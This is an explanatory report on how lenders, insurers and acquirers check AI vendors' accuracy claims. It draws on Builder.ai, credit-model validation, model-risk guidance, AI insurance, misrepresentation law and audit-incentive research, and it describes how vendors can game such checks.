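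Public accounts of the collapse don't describe what the lenders checked before they lent. But comparing reported sales with bank receipts should have raised doubts. If Builder.ai earned $50 million evenly over the year, it had earned about $37.5 million by the start of October and needed more than $180 million in the last three months to meet its forecast.

The receipts themselves may have been inflated. Sun, Bergen and Purnell reported in *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say* that Builder.ai collected close to $60 million from VerSe, an Indian social-media company, between 2021 and 2024 and paid it about the same amount. Their sources said the two companies often provided nothing in return. VerSe denies this and says outside organizations have verified the services. Even if the allegation is true, the payments would have added only about $15 million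 a year to Builder.ai's receipts, far less than the missing revenue. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse* adds that customers had left booked sales unpaid for very long periods, which a lender could also have seen by comparing sales with receipts.

The lenders restructured the loan in March 2025, when the investors put in their $75 million. In May they declared a default. In a memo published by Silicon Canals, Builder.ai's new chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, wrote that the lenders had cited "technical covenant breaches", taken more than $40 million from the company's accounts and insisted on full repayment, despite repeatedly promising to support the turnaround. Sun puts the amount taken at about $37 million. Builder.ai had only $5 million left, and currency controls prevented it from moving that money out of India. It couldn't pay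 its staff and announced that it would enter insolvency.

If the company still owed the full $50 million, the lenders recovered about three quarters of it from the accounts. Much of that cash had probably come from the investors' rescue two months earlier. So the lenders' rights over the bank accounts protected them much better than their assessment of the company's revenue did.

The Pragmatic Engineer interviewed former Builder.ai employees and found that many news reports were wrong to claim that 700 engineers in India had pretended to be the company's AI. About 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used GPT and Claude, and they tested each new base model on their own set of coding problems. Separately, the company used 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers to build apps for customers. UT Ventures still repeated the claim about the 700 engineers in July 2026, as an example of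 a company that secretly relied on human labor.

The mistake matters for due diligence because it suggests the wrong check. An unscripted demonstration of the code generator might have gone well, and the lenders would still have learned nothing about the revenue. A technical reviewer could have helped more by asking how much of each app the software built and how much the contractors built, since that largely determines the profit on each sale.

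US prosecutors have since investigated Builder.ai, and Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) reports that they demanded the former finance chief's communications with the company's UK auditor.

### How lenders examined AI risk in 2026

Much of the 2026 evidence concerns a related risk, that AI will take customers away from ordinary software companies. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) studies business development companies, US funds that lend to small and mid-sized firms and must report every loan. At the end of 2025 these funds had lent around $115 billion to software firms, about a fifth of all their lending. They charged software firms no more than other borrowers, and the interest margins on their loans had been shrinking.

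Avalos and colleagues offer two explanations. The funds may have lent only to software firms as sound as their other borrowers, or competition may have made the funds less careful. Fewer than 1% of the software loans were behind on payments, which favors the first explanation. But a borrower that is losing customers can take a long time to miss a payment, especially if its lender lets it add unpaid interest to the debt. The researchers also mention several recent cases elsewhere in private credit that revealed weak due diligence and cast doubt on the quality of covenants.

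About 60% of the software lending went to firms that borrowed from at least seven of these funds, up from under 10% in 2015. Borrowing from many funds spreads the risk among them but may also weaken the checks. A fund with a small share of a loan has little reason to pay for its own technical review, particularly if it assumes another lender has done one.

Lenders may have become stricter since then. *Private Credit*, a report by the rating agency KBRA, describes lenders that require additional covenants, raise interest margins by a percentage point or more, or refuse to extend loans to companies that AI might disrupt. If a lender would lose 80% of the loan in a default, an extra percentage point compensates for an increase of only 1.25 percentage points in the yearly chance of default. KBRA also identified 165 companies with relatively high AI risk and found that they already had the weakest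 finances in its software and technology group, so a lender that looked only at the accounts would have noticed many of them.

Fishlow and Ismail report in *Private Credit Giants Try to Reassure Investors on AI Risks* that three large lenders reviewed their existing loans for AI risk. Ares hired an outside consultant, who rated about 85% of its software investments as low risk and 1% as high risk. Blackstone used its own scorecard and found that AI threatened less than 5% of its flagship fund's investments. Blue Owl reassessed its loans with new information and found "minimal" risk. These lenders had good reason to reassure their investors, and their results can't be compared because each used a different method. A lender could strengthen its review by predicting how many of its low-risk borrowers will still be paying in two years.

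According to MSCI's *Venture-Debt Loan Marks in Deteriorating Health* (2026), in the third quarter of 2025 lenders valued 24% of venture loans at least 20% below the amount owed, up from 9% in early 2022. The figures cover all kinds of start-ups, so they don't show whether loans to AI companies did better or worse than the rest.

### How a bank validates a credit model

A bank that uses an AI model to approve loans can measure the model's performance directly, because it eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Banks call this validation. The reviewers should be people who didn't build the model and have enough authority to get it changed. They examine its design and data, test it on past loans, compare it with other models, and monitor it once the bank starts using it.

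A bank that tests a model on past loans has to be careful about dates. If the vendor trains the model on loans from 2019 to 2022, the bank can hold back some loans from those years for an out-of-sample test. An out-of-time test uses loans from 2023 and is usually harder, because the economy and the applicants may have changed. In both tests, the model should receive only what the bank knew on the day of each application. If the file includes a payment missed six months after the application, the model will look much better than it is.

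Suppose the bank tests the model on 10,000 loans of $10,000 each from 2023:

| Model's rating | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (2%) | 4,000 | 80 | 92 | 2.3% |
| Medium risk (5%) | 4,000 | 200 | 248 | 6.2% |
| High risk (10%) | 2,000 | 200 | 290 | 14.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 480 | 630 | 6.3% |

The model ranks the three groups correctly but predicts too few defaults in each. Chance could explain the 12 extra defaults in the low-risk group, but it can't reasonably explain the 150 extra defaults overall, which put the total about seven standard deviations above the predicted number if borrowers default independently. If the bank loses $6,000 on each default, the extra defaults cost it $900,000, or 0.9% of the amount it lent.

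The bank could correct the predictions with an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. Multiplying every prediction by 1.31 would give the right total, but the prediction for the high-risk group would still be too low, at 13.1% instead of 14.5%, and the prediction for the low-risk group would be too high. With differences like these, recalibrating the model would be better.

The reviewers can also compare the model with a simpler one, such as a scorecard that adds up points for income, debts and payment history. For a fair comparison, both models should approve the same number of loans. If the AI model's best 8,000 loans contain 340 defaults and the scorecard's best 8,000 contain 380, the AI model saves the bank $240,000. The bank can compare that saving with the vendor's fee and the extra work of explaining rejections to applicants.

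These tests have a serious gap because the bank's past loans went only to people its old method approved. A vendor that promises its model will approve more borrowers is making a claim about people the bank used to reject. The bank could test that claim by lending to a random sample of them. If it made 500 such loans, 15% defaulted, and it lost $6,000 on each default, it would lose $450,000 before counting interest from the other loans. Smaller loans would make the test cheaper, though people may repay them more reliably than larger ones.

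Monitoring extends the comparison to new loans. Since defaults can take years to appear, a bank would usually watch earlier signs, such as the share of borrowers who are 30 days late after six months. It would also compare new applicants with those in the test to detect drift.

### The supervisory guidance in force

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 document that was US regulators' main guidance on such models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

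The new guidance keeps the main parts of validation. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank may use the model before validating it, as long as it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on how the bank organizes its risk management. This wording may make it easier for a bank to defend a small or informal review team.

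The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so many small banks that buy AI models are largely left to their own judgment. The law does require mortgage lenders to keep quality controls on valuation models.

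The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. It applies to a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, but not to an agent that reads an applicant's documents and prepares the decision. The agencies let banks decide which controls suit such systems. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. In June, The Financial Express reported that they had not yet done so and that regulators were paying closer attention to AI at banks.

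In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. One of its five principles is independent validation. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes national approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. A vendor that sells the same model in the UK and the US may therefore face different questions from customers in each country.

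### What a bank can see of a vendor's model

The US agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and to keep checking that the model is accurate and suitable.

A bank can measure performance without any of the withheld material. It can send the vendor several thousand old applications with the outcomes removed, receive a score for each, and compare the scores with the actual outcomes. This test is much like Kennedy's blind test of valuation models, and is likewise less reliable if the vendor has already seen the outcomes, for example because it trained its model on credit-bureau records that include the bank's own borrowers. Using recent loans reduces this risk, but fewer of them have had time to default.

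The test doesn't show why the model works, which makes it harder for the bank to predict when it will stop working. If the bank knows that a model relies heavily on how often applicants change jobs, it will look for trouble when the labor market changes. With only the scores, it would notice a problem only when borrowers began to pay late. The bank should also insist on advance notice of updates and a version number with every score.

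### Investors who buy AI-approved loans

Some companies use AI to select loans that other lenders make and investors buy, often in pools. The investors depend on the company's forecast of defaults, which they can check against the actual defaults in each group of loans made in the same period.

Suppose the platform predicts that 10% of a pool of loans will default over three years, with 40% of those defaults in the first year. Investors should see defaults of 4% after 12 months. If they see 5.2%, defaults are running at 1.3 times the forecast, which points to a three-year total of 13%. This projection assumes that the forecast has the timing right. If borrowers are just defaulting sooner than expected, the total might still be 10%. It helps to compare several groups of loans at the same age. If the newer groups all do worse than the older ones, the platform probably has a problem with its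 model or its applicants.

The fund returns that platforms report are harder to interpret. Calcalist reported that a credit fund run by Pagaya, one of these platforms, lost 4.9% in May 2023, its worst month up to then. A fund can lose money because borrowers default more often than predicted or because it lowers its estimate of what the loans are worth. To judge Pagaya's model, an investor would need the original forecast for each group of loans and the actual defaults as those loans aged.

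The risk that the platform keeps affects how carefully it forecasts losses. US rules generally require whoever packages loans into securities to retain at least 5% of the credit risk, but how much the platform can lose depends heavily on the form of that share. Suppose a $100 million pool loses $3 million more than forecast, and borrowers' interest covers only the forecast losses. A platform that holds 5% of every security in the pool loses $150,000, while one that holds a $5 million piece that absorbs losses first loses the whole $3 million. If the platform earned $4 million in fees for arranging the pool, only the second form gives it a strong reason to avoid an optimistic forecast.

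### Insurance in place of the lender's own check

A small lender may not be able to afford a proper validation. A $100,000 validation would cost a credit union (a non-profit lender owned by its customers) that lends $20 million a year 0.5% of its annual lending. If fifty credit unions each validated the same model, they would spend $5 million. An insurer can examine the model once and spread the cost over all of them.

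Munich Re insures the loan model that MKIII, the vendor with a warranty from Armilla, sells to credit unions. Munich Re says its coverage includes losses from prediction errors, drift, unexpected deviations and shifts in borrower behavior. Coverage for shifts in borrower behavior could be very broad, because more borrowers stop paying in every recession. A credit union should find out whether the policy would treat recession losses as the result of such a shift or as ordinary credit losses. It should also find out what default rate counts as the model's prediction for its own members, who may differ from the borrowers in Munich Re's review.

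Munich Re also covers Barkr (formerly Barker), which values luxury goods that borrowers offer as collateral. Barkr promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re pays what Barkr owes under that promise. Suppose Barkr values a watch at $100,000, the lender lends $60,000, and the watch sells for $50,000 after the borrower defaults. The valuation is off by $50,000, but the lender loses only $10,000, so the contract needs to specify which difference Barkr pays.

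Munich Re says inaccurate prices lead lenders to offer smaller loans against luxury goods than against other assets. With the warranty, the lender might lend $80,000 against the watch. Its loss without the warranty would then be $30,000 instead of $10,000, so it would rely far more on the insurer paying. If it also stopped getting second opinions on expensive items, it would have replaced its own check with Munich Re's.

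Insurance can also replace protection that a lender gives up when it adopts AI. In Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, the regional bank that replaced its property valuers had previously relied on professional indemnity insurance against overvaluation. It worried that its own model would overvalue houses as of the date of signing. A bank insured against such errors would presumably still bear the loss if the valuation was right on that date and prices fell later. When a house sells at a loss three years later, somebody has to work out how much of the loss came from the original error.

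On an earlier version of its product page, Munich Re suggested that a guarantee could replace a long trial before purchase, known as a proof of concept (POC): "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" Skipping the trial is reasonable if the policy pays for the whole loss, but a trial also shows whether the model suits the lender's own applicants, and it can prevent losses that exceed the policy's limit. The US guidance also makes each bank ultimately responsible for managing its own model risk, so a bank can't delegate that responsibility to an insurer.

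Lenders to energy projects have used similar insurance for new technology. Suppose a solar project with a new type of panel expects $1.3 million a year in cash after expenses. Its lender wants this cash to be at least 1.3 times the yearly loan payments, so it would allow payments of up to $1 million. If the lender doubts the panels and assumes 20% less cash, it would allow only $800,000. If an insurer examines the panels and guarantees 95% of the expected cash, the lender could allow $950,000. The lender then doesn't have to judge the technology itself, but it still has to check the insurer's finances and the policy's exclusions.

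Solar panels are easier to insure in this way than credit models. A meter records their output every day, and they usually lose efficiency slowly. A credit model's errors may not show until borrowers have missed several payments, and by then the lender could have approved thousands more loans.

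## What happens when a statement to an insurer or lender is false

Insurers and lenders can't verify everything a vendor tells them, so they also rely on penalties for false statements. Most of these penalties apply only after something has gone wrong.

### False answers on an insurance application

In the US, an insurer that discovers a false statement in an application may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from its start. This is harsher than refusing one claim because the policyholder loses cover for all claims. State laws differ, but the statement usually has to be material, meaning that the truth would have changed the policy's terms or the insurer's decision to sell it.

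In New York, a policyholder can lose a claim because of an innocent misstatement in the insurance application. Barclay Damon's *NYS Appellate Court Dismisses Claim Based on Material Misrepresentations in Insurance Application* describes a case about a residence in which the court held this. The owner argued that his broker had filled in the application and that he had signed it without reading it, but the court rejected this argument. The insurer proved that the misstatement was material with a statement from an underwriting manager and its own policy manual. An AI insurer with a written rule, such as refusing any valuation model with a P10 below 88%, could prove materiality in the same way. An insurer that judges every model individually, as Munich Re does, might find materiality harder to prove.

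Answers given at renewal also matter. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that a federal court in Illinois allowed Berkley to rescind a telecommunications company's policy because the company had not reported a tax audit in its renewal application. A vendor that copies last year's P10 into this year's form takes a similar risk.

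An insurer can weaken its case by failing to act on what it could have known. In a New York case described in Pasich LLP's *First Department Rebuffs Common Insurer Premium, Rescission Claims*, a building's owner had not disclosed one apartment. The insurer had inspected the building to check the number of units and then renewed the policy twice, so the court said it was an open question whether the insurer had given up its right to rescind. Mealey's *Panel Reverses Summary Disposition For Insurer In Auto Policy Rescission Dispute* (2026) reports a Michigan case in which nobody disputed the fraud, but the court ruled against a car insurer that could have discovered a truck's true owner before a fatal accident.

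If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, an insurer that has tested a model will find it harder to argue later that the vendor misled it about the model's accuracy. An insurer that relies on a questionnaire would have a stronger right to rescind the policy, even though an honest applicant can still give wrong answers.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. Its president signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, for administrative access. The policy, which Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million, started on 4 April. Hackers attacked ICS with ransomware in May. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA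 Use* (2022), Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy.

ICS conceded after 51 days. Insurance Journal reports that both sides asked the court to declare the policy void from its start, with each paying its own legal costs. The court therefore never had to decide whether the statement was false or material, which limits the case's value as a precedent.

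Before Travelers sold the policy, ICS had told it about a December 2020 attack in which hackers used an administrator's username and password. Multi-factor authentication is meant to stop such attacks. A technical check before the sale would probably have revealed the gap, but Travelers said it learned of the problem only when it investigated the second attack. An insurer of AI products could make the same mistake if it asks whether a vendor retrains its model every quarter but doesn't check the version history until there is a claim.

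Under the agreement, the policy covers no "person or entity" for any past, present or future claim. Terms like these could hurt an AI vendor's customers. Suppose the valuation vendor owes a lender $700,000 under its guarantee, has $100,000 of its own, and loses its insurance because it gave the insurer a false answer, which the lender never saw. The lender then loses $600,000. A customer that relies on an insured guarantee should ask whether it would still be paid if the vendor had misled the insurer.

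No comparable dispute over a statement about an AI model seems to have become public yet. Insurance Journal's *Policy Rescission* lists a somewhat similar case from 2016, in which a liability insurer accused a maker of surgical robots of hiding injury claims. Alana McMullin, an insurance litigator whom Jergler interviewed, expects the first lawsuits over AI exclusions to involve errors and omissions policies and directors' policies.

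### The UK's graded remedies

US courts may have to choose between full cover and none. In a car insurance case summarized by the State Bar of Michigan, the appeals court held that the trial court abused its discretion by rewriting the policy instead of cancelling it.

UK law provides several intermediate remedies for business insurance. They appear in *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, a schedule to the Insurance Act 2015, and depend on the policyholder's state of mind and on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth:

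| The false or missing statement | The insurer's remedy |
|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Cancel from the start, refuse all claims and keep the premium |
| Neither, but the insurer would have refused cover | Cancel from the start, refuse all claims and return the premium |
| Neither, but the insurer would have set other terms | Apply those terms |
| Neither, but the insurer would have charged more | Reduce each claim in proportion |

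For the last remedy, the insurer pays X% of the claim, where

X = (premium actually charged / higher premium) × 100

Suppose a vendor makes an honest counting mistake and reports a P10 that is too high. The insurer charges $60,000 instead of $90,000. On a $600,000 claim, it pays two thirds, or $400,000, but under New York's rule it might pay nothing.

The proportionate remedy hardly punishes the vendor. If the correct premium of $90,000 consists of $75,000 for expected claims and $15,000 for costs and profit, the vendor saves $30,000 on the premium and gives up $25,000 in expected payments. It has less insurance than it thought, but on average it loses nothing. UK law relies on the first remedy in the table to deter lying, and to use it the insurer has to prove that the vendor acted deliberately or recklessly.

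### False statements to lenders

As with a broken covenant, a lender that discovers a false representation can often demand the whole loan back at once (acceleration) and, if the borrower can't pay, seize the collateral. But these remedies can cost the lender money.

Suppose a bank has lent a vendor $1 million for a year at 10% and then discovers that the vendor's P10 was 84%, not 90% as stated. If the bank demands repayment now, it can collect $700,000 from the vendor's accounts and collateral, and the vendor closes. If it waits, it receives $1.1 million if the vendor survives and $200,000 if it fails, because the vendor will have spent the cash. Waiting is better if the chance of failure is below 44%. The bank would probably use the default to negotiate a higher interest rate or more collateral. Demanding immediate repayment makes more sense when the borrower is failing but still has cash,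 as Builder.ai did when its lenders emptied its accounts.

Lying to a lender can also be a crime. Under US federal law, a borrower who knowingly makes a false statement to influence an insured bank's lending can face up to 30 years in prison, even if the bank loses nothing. Prosecutors can bring wire fraud charges against those who deceive private lenders. A borrower who honestly believed a wrong accuracy figure has not committed these crimes but may still be in default.

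### A loan for an AI product that didn't exist

A lender can also sue the people who deceived it, which may be its only way to recover money if the company has closed. In late 2020, Kevin Kulak made two loans totaling $250,000 to a start-up called Movado, which were meant to convert into shares. He had received a presentation describing a phone app that watched users exercise and coached them automatically. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* (2026), one of the two founders later admitted that no working product had existed at the time and called the autonomous platform a "vision".

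In April 2026, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled that both founders had committed fraud. They argued that the presentation was about the future, but it described the app in the present tense, without caveats. One founder, the company's president, said he was "not a technical person". McCormick held that he should at least have known whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes the ruling as a sign that Delaware courts won't always dismiss inflated AI claims as puffery.

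The ruling came more than five years after the loans, and Kulak had not got his money back. McCormick thought Kulak had likely spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lawyers for the related claims he brought on the company's behalf. Many lenders with $250,000 at stake would have given up.

Prosecutors have pursued larger cases. Deneys' *AI washing and D&O insurance* describes securities-fraud charges against a director of a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was "effectively 0%" and that workers secretly processed the orders. The company had raised more than $40 million. Deneys adds that directors' insurance would not cover a fraud as clear as the one alleged, so the investors couldn't count on an insurer to repay them.

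### Two accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Pieces Technologies, which sells software that drafts clinical summaries for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general, who had called the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. "Likely inaccurate" is a weaker finding than a measured error rate would have been. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it had done nothing wrong and had stated its rate accurately.

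The claim would take a great deal of work to check. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination, by the same arithmetic as for missed frauds. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, which is more than enough. But if a clinician needed five minutes for each, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

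Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The settlement focuses instead on disclosure, requiring the firm, Pieces, to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them for five years.

Workado's claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate was much easier to test. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company applied the figure to all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC cited an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose writing, hardly better than the 50% that guessing would have scored if half of the test texts were AI-written.

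A customer could have discovered this by testing the detector on 20 texts of known origin. A detector that is 98% accurate would get 17 or fewer right less than 1% of the time, while one that is 53% accurate would almost always get 17 or fewer right.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, the sanction was an order barring future claims without evidence, and it became final on 28 August 2025. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

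Regulators brought both of these cases. Kulak's lawsuit shows that a lender can win a fraud case over AI, but the dispute was about whether a product existed, not how accurate it was. Insurers and lenders may settle disputes over accuracy privately, or they may rarely discover that a figure was wrong.

### Insurance for the buyer of a company

The buyer of a company can purchase representations and warranties insurance, which pays if the seller's representations turn out to be false. The policyholder usually did not make the false statement, so the statement is a reason for the insurer to pay rather than to refuse. Lockton's *Transaction Liability Market Update 2025* (2025) reports that the broker's clients have submitted more than 750 claims and that insurers have denied 2% of them.

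In about 65% of the policies Lockton placed in 2024 and 2025, the buyer could recover from the seller only for fraud, up from 42% in 2021. Suppose a buyer with such a policy pays $100 million for the valuation vendor after the seller represents that P10 is at least 90%, but P10 is really 84% and the company is worth only $80 million. The buyer bears the first $500,000 of the loss, which is typical for a deal of this size. Financier Worldwide's *Managing transactional risk* (2026), a discussion among practitioners, puts the usual policy limit at 10% of the price, so the insurer pays $10 million. The buyer's total loss is the remaining $10 million, including the first $500,000. If the seller made an honest mistake, it keeps the extra $20 million.

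Hilary Weiss, one of the practitioners, asks whether sellers who are liable only for fraud still have enough reason to be careful. In Lockton's data, buyers have so far made claims on 7% of the 2024 policies where the seller was liable only for fraud, and on 6% of those where the seller kept some further liability. This is a weak test, since more claims may still arrive and the second group of sellers kept only part of the risk.

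The insurer's main protection is the buyer's own investigation. David Seno, another participant, says underwriters limit cover of each representation to what the buyer has examined, and that buyers still don't investigate AI thoroughly enough. Timothy Grosso thinks buyers are generally taking a reasonable approach. Foley Hoag's *M&AI* reports that underwriters have started to investigate AI themselves, and Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* says they ask for more detail about data sources and model governance.

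They have little time to do it. Paul Hastings' *Insuring the Deal* puts the insurer's first questions one to two weeks before signing. A blind test like Kennedy's, in which vendors return valuations within 48 hours, would fit in that period if someone had the addresses and prices ready.

Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) warns that an insurer may not want to cover inaccurate outputs or underperformance if the company for sale can't show clear testing procedures and benchmarks. An exclusion might cover one dataset or everything connected with the company's AI. If the company's only product is a model, the broader exclusion would remove most of the policy's value. In 2025, Lockton saw few exclusions written for particular deals, though some insurers excluded copyright claims if a company trained its own model on public data.

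### Whether a false answer pays

The vendor in the earlier example could spend $30,000 a year on monitoring and retraining to cut its chance of a $1 million loss from 8% to 3%. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, full cover would cost $30,000 if the vendor does the work and $80,000 if it admits that it doesn't. An honest vendor would do the work and pay $60,000 in total for the work and the cover.

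A dishonest vendor could skip the work, tell the insurer it does it, and pay only $30,000. That saving is certain. The penalty comes only if there is a loss, the insurer discovers the false answer, and the vendor still has something to lose:

Expected penalty = q × d × min(A, L)

Here q is the chance of a loss, d is the chance that the insurer then discovers the false answer and refuses to pay, A is the vendor's assets and L is the refused claim. The vendor can't lose more than it has, so the formula uses the smaller of A and L. The table assumes q is 8% and d is 50%, and ignores any refund of the premium.

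| Vendor | Loss if the insurer refuses | Expected penalty | Total cost of lying | Compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 in assets | $200,000 | $8,000 | $38,000 | $22,000 cheaper |
| $750,000 in assets | $750,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | The same |
| $5 million in assets | $1 million | $40,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 dearer |
| $5 million in assets, and would lose $2 million in future profits | $3 million | $120,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 dearer |

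The threat therefore works best on established vendors with a reputation to protect, and worst on start-ups with too few assets to pay much of a court judgment, whose customers would bear most of the loss. The 50% chance of discovery is an assumption, since insurers don't publish how often they discover false answers. For the third vendor, lying costs less than honesty if that chance is below 37.5%.

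Overconfidence also makes the penalty less of a deterrent. If the third vendor believes that its chance of a loss without monitoring is only 3%, it will calculate an expected penalty of $15,000 and think that lying saves money. A vendor that doesn't monitor its model is particularly likely to underestimate its risk in this way.

A vendor that doesn't know its answer is false won't weigh the penalty, but a strict rule like New York's gives it some reason to check before signing. If the third vendor thinks its answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected penalty is $4,000, so a check is worth paying for only if it costs less than that.

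Prison and personal liability can deter a founder whose company has nothing to lose, but only if the founder expects an investigation. An insurer could also check for false answers before a loss occurs. If an audit costs a dishonest start-up $100,000 in extra premiums and lost sales, the yearly chance of an audit would need to be about 22% to cancel the start-up's $22,000 advantage from lying.

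## How the checks fail and how they can be gamed

A vendor can mislead an insurer without giving any false answers for an audit to catch. Suppose a valuation vendor has 20 customers with 250 sales each, and its long-run P10 is 88% for all of them. The customers' figures will vary by chance by about two percentage points around 88%. If the vendor sends the insurer only the five best records, their average will be about 90.5%, and the model will appear to meet a 90% threshold. Because every number is correct, the insurer may have no grounds to rescind the policy.

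### Selected records and leaked questions

The upper bound on the miss rate doesn't protect the insurer here, because it only accounts for chance in a random sample, and this vendor chose the records after seeing the results. The insurer would have to get the full list of customers, compare it with the vendor's invoices, and pick the records itself. The insurer should also fix the dates in advance, because a vendor with three years of monthly figures can start the record just after its worst month.

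Public benchmarks allow the same kind of selection. If ten versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best of them will score nearly 83% on average on a test of 500 questions. The vendor can publish that score and leave out the other nine.

In April 2025, Meta advertised second place for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta had earned that place with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download came 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. An underwriter who used the ranking to judge a product built on Llama 4 would have been relying on a different version's results. The ranking also measures which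 answers people prefer, not how accurate they are.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data unintentionally, because people copy public benchmarks across the web. A model that has memorized 200 of 1,000 answers and gets 80% of the other questions right will score 84%. An insurer can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores, though a lower score on the new questions may only mean that they are harder.

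An AI product can meet its guarantee and still make expensive errors, even when the vendor reports its data completely and honestly. Suppose a fraud detector catches 980 frauds averaging $500 and misses 20 averaging $40,000. It has met a guarantee to catch 98% of frauds, but it has stopped $490,000 of fraud and let through $800,000. A vendor could cause this unintentionally by tuning its detector to the guaranteed metric, which counts small and large frauds equally. The guarantee could instead cover the share of fraud stopped by dollar value, but a few large cases would then decide each year's result, so the insurer would need a longer record to price it.

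### Changes after the test

A vendor may have its agent tested on an expensive base model and later send most of the work to a cheaper one. If the expensive model fails on 1% of tasks and the cheaper one on 3%, moving 80% of the tasks raises the overall failure rate to 2.6%. The agent keeps the same name, prompt and certificate, and the insurer still bases its premium on the 1% rate.

To catch this, an insurer could keep a private set of 500 test cases and run it on every release. An alarm set at ten failures would go off more than 80% of the time after the switch and only about 3% of the time without one. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, the alarm would go off only about 22% of the time.

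The vendor could also switch models between releases, so the insurer would need a log of which model handled each task. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with base model providers to monitor a policyholder's usage and safeguards. A provider's billing records would show a switch to one of its own cheaper models. If the vendor switched to a competing provider's model, the records would show only a drop in usage, which could have other causes.

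Checks can fail without any deception when a customer starts using the same product for a different task. If a law firm starts using a certified document summarizer to draft advice to clients, the test results no longer measure the risk. Munich Re's guarantees cover only the agreed uses, so a customer that goes beyond them may be uninsured without realizing it.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

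Most outside auditors work for the company they examine and can lose its business by being strict. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost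 about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly moved half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
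- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates from their boilers, but 59% of the rechecks were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very clean one:

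| Share of particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this share by about 80%. Plants under the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced it most.

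Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Comparing each firm's audits under the two systems showed a similar improvement, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the new system. This suggests that accreditation alone won't solve the problem.

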